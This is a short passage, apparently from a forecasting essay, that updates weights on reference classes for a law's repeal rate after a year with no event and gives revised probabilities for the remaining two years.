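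Each year the law lasts is evidence against the high rate. Suppose nothing has happened by the end of 2029. We can update the weights by multiplying each one by the probability of this outcome under its class's rate, then rescaling them to add up to one. The weight on the AI laws falls from 40 to 28 percent, and the weight on general repeal rises from 20 to 26 percent. With these new weights, the chance of an event in the remaining two years is about 15 percent before adjustment and 18 percent after it.
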